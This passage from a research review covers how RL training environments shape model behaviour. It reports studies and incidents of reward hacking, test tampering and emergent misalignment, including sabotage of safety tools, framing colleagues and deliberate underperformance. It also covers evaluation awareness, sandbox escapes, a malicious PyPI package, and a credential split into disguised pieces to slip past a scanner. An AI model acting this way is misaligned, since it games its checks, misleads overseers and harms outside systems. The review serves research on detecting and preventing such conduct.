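A developer could tune a fixed difficulty range for one environment, but not practically for hundreds. When Zeng and colleagues trained on 256 environments together, the highest level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 across environments. A range that suits an environment where the model has reached level 12 is too hard for one where it hasn't mastered level 0. This may be why their models did worse with a fixed range of 0–20 in every environment than with the adaptive rule, even though the fixed range included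 every level the adaptive rule had used.

A developer can easily adjust a task's difficulty when a program can generate longer lists for it. A coding task or an expense report can't be adjusted this way, so the developer needs another method.

### Changing an environment to target a weakness

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, offer one way to do this. Their software sits between the model and an existing environment and changes how the environment behaves without altering its code or grader. It can change the starting state, for example by hiding the mug in a drawer so that the model has to search for it. It can change the rules or what the model sees, for example by rejecting a bug fix until the model has run the tests. It can also join two tasks into a longer one. Most of these changes are probably what He and colleagues would call structural variants, since the underlying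 world stays the same.

A language model chooses the changes to the starting state and the rules. It reads several of the learner's attempts at a task, looks for a weakness such as repeating the same commands, and writes a change that should force the learner to deal with it. If the learner always fails the altered task, or the task is too easy, the language model revises or discards the change. The same model writes the changes and attempts the tasks, so the learner isn't copying a stronger model.

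Huang and colleagues compared up to 300 targeted environments with equal numbers of original environments and SWE-smith-generated environments. Each environment here is a single coding task with its setup. The table gives success rates with 300 environments of each kind on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

| Source of environments | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7% |
| SWE-smith | 50.4% |
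| Original | 52.1% |
| Targeted | 54.8% |

In this test, the researchers had the model summarise its attempts as written skills, such as running the failing test before and after a fix. With 300 environments, it had 15 skills, and the system added relevant ones to the prompt during the benchmark. Because the model was not retrained, the results show that targeted environments produced better advice, but not that they would produce a larger gain from RL.

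The advantage of targeted environments over the original ones is also uncertain. It is 2.7 points, the same as the standard deviation across repeated runs with targeted environments in a related test on the same benchmark. But targeted environments did better on average on all five benchmarks tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall result. Their curve was still rising at 300, while the other two had flattened.

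In a separate experiment that used RL to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, targeting helped mainly with tasks like those in training. The success rate on familiar kinds of ALFWorld task was 87.9% after training in altered versions of the environment, compared with 81.4% after training in the original. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the altered versions gave 88.8% and the original 89.6%. In WebShop, success rose only from 66.0% to 67.4%. Targeting had been more useful with written skills, where it improved ALFWorld scores on unfamiliar kinds of task by 9 points. Nobody has shown that it improves RL transfer to entirely different environments.

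### What a buyer could measure first

Sampling attempts is the check that needs the least compute. Without any training, a developer can run its current model 16 times on each of 100 tasks and count how many tasks give mixed rewards and how many always fail. A task that always fails may have a faulty grader. The same attempts give the average length of the observations and of successful sessions. These figures are worth recording, but four environments are too few to justify paying more for long descriptions.

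The model's attempts at a new environment can also show whether that environment duplicates others. A developer could compare it with existing environments by checking which abilities they require and whether their gradients conflict, as Zhu and colleagues did. SearchQA's effect on WebShop suggests defining those abilities by what the model has to do, such as writing a good search query, because the subject matter can be misleading.

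Only a training run can measure transfer directly. Liu and colleagues' ALFWorld runs used 16 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task, so a 150-step run took 19,200 attempts on eight A100 processors. A developer could do a run of this size on a sample of the new environment, then test the model on held-out environments and on skills it already had. The developer should start from the model it plans to train, because an environment's value changed with model size and earlier training. It should also repeat the run, because many of the differences in these studies are only a few points.

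The trial needs to compare the new environment with the same amount of extra training in environments the developer already owns. Some of those could have harder tasks, a different starting state or distracting text. If training in them improves the held-out scores as much as training in the new environment does, the developer has little reason to buy the new one.

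## What happens to a model's conduct when environments reward the wrong thing?

RL reinforces whatever the grader accepts, so a faulty grader can lead a model to learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task's designer intended. A developer who trains on hundreds of environments will probably include some with faulty graders, so it matters whether the resulting bad habits stay in those environments or change how the model behaves elsewhere.

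### How a flawed grader teaches a shortcut

Suppose a task asks for a function that counts the days between two dates, and the grader tests it on three pairs of dates. The model can pass by writing a working function, or by opening the test file and writing a program that returns the three expected numbers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls passing the second program a silent false positive, because the grader accepts a wrong answer and nothing alerts the developer.

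If one of eight attempts passes honestly, one passes by copying the expected numbers and six fail, GRPO gives both successes an advantage of about +1.73, so the update makes both approaches more likely. On a task that the model can't solve honestly, copying may be the only success, and the update then reinforces it more strongly. This is most likely on hard tasks, which developers value most, because they have the fewest honest successes. Keeping only tasks that the model has solved at least once doesn't help, since a copied answer also counts as a solution.

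As training continues, the shortcut appears in more groups, though the training reward looks excellent throughout. Once nearly every attempt uses the shortcut, the rewards are all equal and no longer push the model towards writing a real function.

How often a grader makes mistakes matters less than whether the model can learn to cause them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), summarised in the review *Checking the Checkers*, tested this on arithmetic problems. With an accurate grader, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the grader wrongly accepted answers that mentioned "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, because the model could earn the reward by writing that word. The model did not learn to exploit an error that occurred only half the time. The review also describes a Qwen model that scored 72% on MATH-500 when the grader reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and 76% when the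 grader made no errors. MATH-500 makes Qwen models look better than they are, but random errors plausibly do less harm because no behaviour reliably triggers them.

Some real leaks are similarly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on short Python problems with ordinary tests and with improved ones. According to the review, the weaker tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but performance on separate tests hardly changed. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps, so the model apparently never learned to exploit the weaker tests.

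### How common the flaws are

Many public coding tasks have weak graders. In an audit that the review describes, an automated attacker searched for wrong fixes that would pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified and for at least 25% of tasks from another collection, R2E-Gym. These figures therefore show how many tasks a model could exploit, which may be far more than it would exploit during ordinary training.

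Developers find further flaws once training starts. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of cooperating agents, describes an audit before training and 305 more fixes to 114 environment repositories during the run. Some public environments leaked the answer through a repository's history or a leftover branch, and others had empty task descriptions.

*Maco-RL* (2026) gives a rare measurement of how often models copy exposed solutions. In an early run, they did so in 12% of all attempts at one set of coding tasks, and in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. Hacking can therefore make up a much larger share of the rewarded attempts a model learns from than of its attempts overall. Such counts are uncertain, though, because *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) points out that an agent may open a file out of curiosity without meaning to cheat.

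Anthropic's environments had problems too, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese news report on a statement the company published in August 2026. In February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview and undid three days of training. In April, it stopped changing its production environments for about a month and reviewed them. More than 10% of the environments had problems, including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. The share with exploitable graders may be lower, since a broken task may just be impossible to complete.

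### Hacking on other tasks

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a simple environment in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the test file, so it can also pass by changing the test.

When the researchers trained eight models with RL alone, two learned to cheat. They then trained the other six to imitate about 15,600 successful attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini before RL. About 1.2% of those attempts were hacks, which the filter had kept because they passed the test. During RL, two of the six models reached a peak of cheating in 80–90% of their attempts, while the other four stayed below 20%.

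The habit also appeared in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a language model judged to be cheating rose from 3% to 38% for one Qwen model and from 4% to 41% for another. In the number game, these models mostly rewrote the test, but in HumanEval they wrote the expected answers into the program. The models seem to have learned to look for shortcuts in general, although the imitation stage contributed to this along with RL.

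Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained two larger open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, in varied coding environments that required many different hacks. After training, both models attempted hacks much more often in unfamiliar environments, but the hacking spread unevenly, and the models often gave up after one exploit. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a collection of tricks, with only a weak drive to seek reward by any means.

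In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. Every model exploited loopholes in most of the settings, and RL training for reasoning substantially increased how often they did so.

### Anthropic's study of wider misconduct

More seriously, a model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to lie or sabotage work when no test is involved. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for harmful behaviour that narrow training produces in unrelated situations. In the best-known example, which comes from imitation training, models trained to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

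In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from RL in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Anthropic further trained a pretrained model on synthetic documents, such as invented articles and blog posts, that described ways to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers then briefly trained it on transcripts from an earlier coding run before starting RL. In another version of the experiment, they described the hacks in the prompt instead.

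The RL tasks came from real coding environments that Anthropic had used to develop Claude (IBTimes UK, *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*). Yudelson and Ivanov report that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to discover the hacks without the preparation. The study therefore shows what can happen after a model learns to hack, but doesn't measure how often ordinary training teaches it to.

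Anthropic then tested the model in six evaluations outside the training tasks. These included questions about its goals and simulated situations in which it could disable a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The model pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a case in which researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself, and it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. IBTimes UK reported in a headline that the model hid dangerous intent 70% of the time, but the headline doesn't state what the 70% is a share of, so the figure can't be treated as a rate of misconduct in ordinary use.

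According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, giving the model varied safety training, and telling it during RL that hacking was acceptable. Narrower safety training worked less well. The Decoder reports that after standard training on human feedback, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when programming.

Inoculation prompting means telling a model that cheating is acceptable. When a grader rewards a shortcut that the instructions forbid, the model gets practice at breaking rules. Allowing the shortcut makes training less likely to strengthen a general tendency towards misconduct, because using it no longer breaks a rule. The model still learns to hack, however.

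### Mixed results from replications

Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. When the prompt described three hacks, all four models learned to use them, but misconduct was much less consistent. The four prompted runs with the most striking examples of misconduct had average misalignment rates of only 4–6% across evaluations. After training on synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and had average rates of 6–13%, but neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack.

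Most of the increase in misconduct came from one evaluation, in which an Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of simulations, compared with its average misconduct rate of 13%. Training on the documents also made two models more misaligned before any RL, an effect Anthropic had not seen. A model trained without access to the hacks became slightly more misaligned too, so hacking does not explain all of the measured misalignment.

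Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail, and described the available hacks in the prompt. After 24 training steps, models that learned to hack did so in almost every attempt, and their misalignment scores rose as they hacked more often. Scores did not rise this way in models trained on a repaired version of the environment. Inoculation prompting also kept scores close to those of models that had never hacked.

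Yudelson and Ivanov saw almost no misconduct beyond reward hacking, and their models scored near zero on Anthropic's six evaluations. The models had found the hacks on their own during RL, with no documents or hints. The researchers tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt that called hacking unsafe and unacceptable. The models soon returned to hacking, but their other behavior did not get worse.

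Both models became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to imitate insecure code, so they were not immune to misalignment. One possible explanation is that synthetic documents teach a model to think of reward hacking as a single trait of a bad character, while a model that discovers many separate tricks does not connect them in this way. However, Jose and Stastny found wider misconduct in models that had read no such documents. Their prompts did describe the hacks, so explicit descriptions may matter whether they appear in documents or instructions. The studies also differ in models, training length and tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

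Published results may make the effect look more reliable than it is. In a comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post, a reader says that several earlier attempts to produce it through RL failed and went unpublished. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a related difficulty. The group made so little progress with RL that it switched to having models imitate hacks.

Training can also cause misalignment even when it involves no reward hacking. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes RL in which the grader gave higher rewards to inaccurate answers, and the resulting models misbehaved more broadly. The effect was weaker in models that had already had safety training. Imitating harmless cheating can have a similar effect. Yudelson and Ivanov summarise an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which models were trained to imitate an assistant that gamed toy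 tasks, many unrelated to computers. The models then gamed unfamiliar tasks, and some also became misaligned in other ways.

### Misconduct limited to graded tasks

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment is probably closer to what developers face, because it used flaws from real training. ITmedia reports that the company trained a model on 80 production environments in which it had found reward hacking or considered it possible. In simulations, the model tried to escape its sandbox, attack other systems and change its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as dangerously.

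Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes what appears to be the same model, nicknamed Hacker Opus. On tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it agreed to such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Its misconduct had spread to new tasks, but not to every situation.

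A model's focus on its grader can have consequences outside training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the research organisation METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

### How many flawed environments are enough

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the share of flawed environments in an RL mixture and measures the model's conduct elsewhere. Jose and Stastny compared an environment in which every task was exploitable with one in which none was. Anthropic's 80 environments were all known or suspected to be exploitable. The released models' better behaviour suggests that a mixture with some flawed environments can be much safer than one made up entirely of them, but those models may also have had more safety training.

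In the closest experiment on shares, *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small network, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the grader's overall error rate.

Before RL, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the answers that earned a reward. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each of the 64 problems rewarded a different wrong answer. When all 64 rewarded the same wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16.0% and ranged from 2% to 56% across runs. A flaw that recurs across environments is therefore more dangerous than an equal number of unrelated flaws.

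This happens because all the problems use the same weights. When a grader rejects a wrong answer, that answer scores below average, so the update makes it less likely on other problems too. If the grader accepts it, the update makes it more likely. Li and colleagues confirmed this by giving each problem its own copy of the network, which eliminated the effect of sharing a wrong answer.

When half of the problems accepted a particular wrong answer and the rest accepted only correct ones, the shared network ended up using the wrong answer less than a simpler comparison model with separate parameters for each problem. Sound graders can thus dilute the effect of flawed ones. But the share of flawed problems at which hacking rose above its starting level was about 27% with GRPO and 7% with a simpler training method. Because this threshold varied with the method, neither figure is a safe limit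 for developers. The study measured only wrong answers to multiplication problems and did not test wider conduct.

The mechanism suggests that some sound environments weaken a bad habit more than others. If a model has learned to copy expected outputs from test files, a coding environment with additional hidden tests would penalise this. A mathematics problem with no test file would probably do little to discourage the habit, because the model would have no chance to try it.

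Imitation experiments show that even a small share of demonstrations that hack the reward can lead a model to hack in later RL. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Models trained with 5% were the slowest to start hacking in later RL, but one Llama model still reached a hacking rate of about 80%, the same as with larger shares. One Qwen model levelled off at 19%, compared with roughly 45–52% with larger shares. The 5%, 10% and 20% figures are shares of demonstrations, not of RL tasks, all of which were exploitable.

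Dilution can also hide misconduct from ordinary tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 25.0% when it was asked to format its answers like code. With only 20% insecure code, the rate in that format was still 22.3%, and even 5% produced some misalignment. If RL works similarly, a developer who adds sound environments should also test the model in settings that resemble the flawed ones.

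### Repairing graders and changing instructions

Fixing the environment removes the problem at its source and can be cheap. *Checking the Checkers* describes an automated process that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for a total of $3.60, whereas a new task often costs hundreds of dollars. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), better protection of the grader and tighter limits on file access reduced hacking from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). The benchmark tested finished models, so its results don't show how long the protection would last against a model learning to get around it during training.

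A developer who can't fix every wrongly accepted answer should start with the ones a model is likely to repeat across tasks. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. Removing a wrong answer shared by all problems gave higher final accuracy than removing scattered ones, by 8 points in one setting and 38 in another. The training reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the difference.

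Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies for the Qwen model that cheated most. All of them reduced hacking below 20%, but prompts that forbade it also made the model worse at solving the problems. With the strictest prompt, the honest success rate fell to zero. Reducing the reward whenever the model tampered with a file let honest success recover and keep improving. Removing the cheating demonstrations before training worked best, with an honest success rate of about 78%.

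Inoculation prompting is useful when a developer can't find every flaw in advance, but it is less reliable than fixing the flaws. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from it, according to Jose and Stastny. Anthropic's alignment blog notes that longer training sometimes weakens it. In Dubiński and colleagues' imitation experiments, harmless instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt could still trigger misconduct. This effect was weaker, but still present, when the model trained on its own outputs, as it does in RL.

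The wording also has to be in the prompt during RL. Jose and Stastny tried to teach the same message before RL, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find faults in environments. The model came to describe hacking more favourably and defended that view when challenged. After RL, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models not trained on the documents.

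## How do the setting and variety of environments shape what a model pursues?

Even with an accurate grader, a model can learn a different goal from the one its designers intended. If two goals earn the same reward in every training environment, the reward doesn't show which one the model is learning. The difference appears only in situations where the goals conflict.

### Running past the coin

In the platform game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent earns the same reward by seeking the coin or by running to the right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on ordinary levels and tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation,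 meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a replication, trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin in the same place. The agent learned to run and jump, but it collected 59.1% of the coins when they were placed randomly. A baseline agent collected 55.5%, which gives a rough idea of how often an agent that ignores the coin runs into it by accident.

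Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test, and larger shares helped more. This is surprising because changing 2% of levels gives agents little extra reward for seeking the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin still collects it in 55% of the changed levels, it loses the reward in only about 0.9% of all training levels.

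The variation has to make the two goals conflict often enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) found that in CoinRun, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere. A similar change worked less well in a maze where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner. When they placed the cheese at random in a region around that corner, the agent kept heading for the corner unless the region was quite large. Presumably the corner was still close enough to the cheese to be a good guide.

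Agents can also learn to pursue a useful step as a goal in itself. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

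Ordinary RL maximises average reward, so rare levels where two goals call for different behaviour have little influence on what the agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on the levels with the most regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret on levels where the coin has moved, so it would train on those levels more often. In theory, an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation. In experiments without language models, the method reduced misgeneralisation but did not eliminate it.

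### Following the user or the grader

A CoinRun agent has to infer its goal from rewards, whereas a language model can read what the user wants. But if the grader is accurate, a model earns the same reward whether it tries to do what the user asked or tries to satisfy the grader. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect. Even if an engineer's labels are always right during training, the model may learn to predict the engineer's label instead of judging the code. The two methods give different answers only when the engineer makes a mistake. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how often this problem arises.

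Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3. They used several checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a run of RL aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented papers and news articles. For one copy, the articles stated that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the articles stated the reverse. The researchers then measured

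grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − share when the other authority prefers them

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

The gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. It stayed small when the articles set two other authorities against each other, so RL seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular. The effect extended to honesty in a test where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then faced a task that required it. What the articles had said about the grader affected whether the model kept its promise much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

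To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a GPT-OSS model that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. The gap was 86 points for this model and 33 for the original. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler demonstration, in which a model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities-focused RL continued.

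Flawed graders could have contributed to the change in o3, but they are probably not the main cause. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined part of o3's capabilities training and found very little successful reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues did not train a second model on a different mixture of environments, so their results don't show whether more variety would have prevented the change. The equivalent of moving the coin would be to include tasks where the model sees a misleading hint about grading but earns the reward by following the user.

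### Recognising a test

RL can also make a model more likely to reason about being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported how often o3 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, which checks for misconduct. Schoen and Nitishinskaya recount that the rate on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during capabilities-focused RL, although the training included no alignment environments. The rate on capability tests stayed at zero.

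A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI and Apollo found that reasoning about being tested affected how often the released version of o3 misbehaved. But it didn't always improve the model's behaviour. In many of the alignment tests, misconduct stayed common or increased during RL, even as the model reasoned more about how it was being graded.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya define metagaming as any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Metagaming increased in both alignment and capability tests. In one alignment test it rose while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase wasn't just a result of the model writing more.

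Their most informative comparison used a question-and-answer test whose prompt said the model was being evaluated. In one version, scoring above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and in the other, scoring below it would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during RL only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to do badly on purpose. Both versions looked equally artificial, so that can't explain the difference.

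Later training, which included alignment training, had mixed effects. The table gives percentages of samples from late in capabilities-focused RL and from the released model.

| Test | Metagaming, late RL | Metagaming, released | Misconduct, late RL | Misconduct, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9 | 2.7 | 95.2 | 0.7 |
| Scoring badly on purpose | 23.5 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
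| Claiming to finish an impossible coding task | 62.1 | 58.3 | – | – |

Even the large drop in the first row is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned not to write such reasoning down. The same uncertainty affects Apollo's comparison of newer models. According to the trade outlet Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

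Schoen and Nitishinskaya argue that reasoning about feedback is useful in so many environments that large-scale RL may generally encourage it. This is plausible, but they did not vary the training environments to test it.

### Whether realism helps

A model may suspect a test because of the task or because of its surroundings. To separate these causes, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) recreated, in the test environment, ordinary jobs that staff at the AI Security Institute had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These tasks were harmless and familiar, so extra suspicion should come mainly from the environment.

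*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) summarises evidence that realism reduces models' suspicion that they are being tested. Models continuing real conversations, with personal details removed, showed evaluation awareness at close to the rate seen in ordinary use. In a study of Gemini agents, making environments more realistic and giving fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. The study made both changes at once, though, and fewer nudges should reduce sabotage even without added realism.

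Models don't always react to an obvious simulation. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlling simulated robots rarely remarked that the camera images did not look like photographs. On hazardous tasks where their reasoning was readable, models suspected a test in 19% of single-reply episodes and 6% of continuous-control episodes. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, so a test that arouses suspicion may make a model look safer than it is.

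These studies changed how realistic the tests were after training had finished, so they don't show whether training a model in more realistic environments would make it less likely to look for signs of a test.

Anthropic conjectures that models may mistake the real world for a simulation because they practise in simulations so often that they assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In 2026, several Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests after being told in their prompts that they had no access to it. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated.

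Anthropic searched the training records for similar reasoning. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's RL episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that the website or application was fake, which was true in training. Many of these episodes involved computer-use tasks with no working solution. On the relevant tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late, so RL doesn't appear to have reinforced this excuse.

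Mythos 5's mistaken belief that the internet wasn't real also doesn't fully explain what it did. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original session and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies shown each piece of evidence without the preceding session were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls the model's reasoning biased because it interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

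### Continuing past a boundary

Training on long tasks could encourage a model to exceed its authority even if the grader is accurate. Suppose a model is rewarded only for finishing a job, and every task has a legitimate solution. Trying another route after each obstacle then earns more reward than stopping. If none of the tasks contains a boundary the model should respect, a model that would respect one gets the same reward as a model that wouldn't.

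OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes behaviour that fits this account in a model trained to work independently for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often looked for a way around them. In one case, it was told to post results only on Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an access credential, so the model split the credential into disguised pieces to get it through.

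OpenAI attributes these incidents to the model's persistence, but it published no comparison of similar models trained with and without long tasks. The new model may also have been better at finding weaknesses. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training this skill kept the model within its limits for longer. Forgetting could therefore explain some of the overreach, but probably not the disguised credential, because the model wrote that it was trying to get past the scanner.

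Some newer models overreach less than earlier ones. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, while two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, tried in 15% and 0%. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking during training explains most of the differences between models, but has not confirmed this.

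Anthropic's best evidence comes from the version of Claude Opus that it deliberately trained in exploitable environments. This model attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the eight production models never did. Anthropic also claims that remaining flaws in its production environments contributed to the real incidents, but this is a hypothesis.

### Why Anthropic paused some environments

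After the incidents, Anthropic also paused the use of its higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives containment and monitoring as the reason. The company had relied largely on each test environment being set up correctly, with little to stop a model if the setup was wrong.

Anthropic first built a classifier for use in evaluations. It blocks attempts to probe or escape the sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. During the pause in RL, Anthropic adapted the classifier for RL so that training would not give the model an incentive to evade it. By 31 August, most RL had resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand, and others needed an improved version of the classifier.

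The pause was separate from Anthropic's April review of its environments. It was a precaution about containment, so it isn't evidence that the paused environments had taught models to exceed their authority.

### Environments that teach honesty and restraint

Developers can also build environments that reward good conduct directly. For example, Anthropic takes an existing task, makes it impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. This works like moving the coin, because the model can no longer finish the task while respecting its limits.

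Training a model on situations that closely resemble a particular test has limited benefits. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague in simulated situations. Training Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate about 10,000 examples of refusing similar temptations reduced its misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding examples of good ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%.

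A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well in these situations and gave better results on a broader assessment of the model's conduct. These experiments used imitation, but Kutasov and colleagues say the same prompts have similar effects in RL.

They then varied the environments in RL itself. The original environments were mostly chats in which a user made a harmful request. They left those requests unchanged but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools, though the tools were never useful. Mixing these versions with the originals made the model improve faster in the blackmail and sabotage situations.

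*Teaching Claude Why* says in its introduction that these changes reduced misconduct substantially, but its results section calls the improvement small but significant. The test situations involved tools, so part of the benefit may have come from making training look more like the test. The changes probably took little extra work, since they reused the same requests and needed no working tools.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) provides evidence that training a model to behave well can generalise widely. After RL on examples of beneficial traits, a model did better than one trained with the same amount of compute on 44 of 53 separately built tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking. The average improvement was 9.1 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety in the training.

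The most direct evidence about adding alignment environments comes from Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained one version of the model with a few early environments that taught it to respect boundaries, and another without them but with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. It released the second version because employees found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. Weak evidence also suggested that the boundary environments made the model lazy. Anthropic now doubts that they caused the laziness and believes that removing them was a mistake.

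A later comparison measured biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. A checkpoint from midway through RL averaged about 5.2. Continuing training from there with a broader set of alignment environments lowered the score to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which had started from the same checkpoint, scored 4.1.

The broader set may have helped because it was more varied or because it gave the model more alignment training overall. The penalty for asking questions could also have worsened the released model's score, since a model that avoids asking is more likely to proceed when it is unsure whether it has the authority to. Anthropic did not publish the number of environments in either run, so the result can't show how quickly the benefit of adding environments would shrink.

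## Do developers need as many environments as they are buying?

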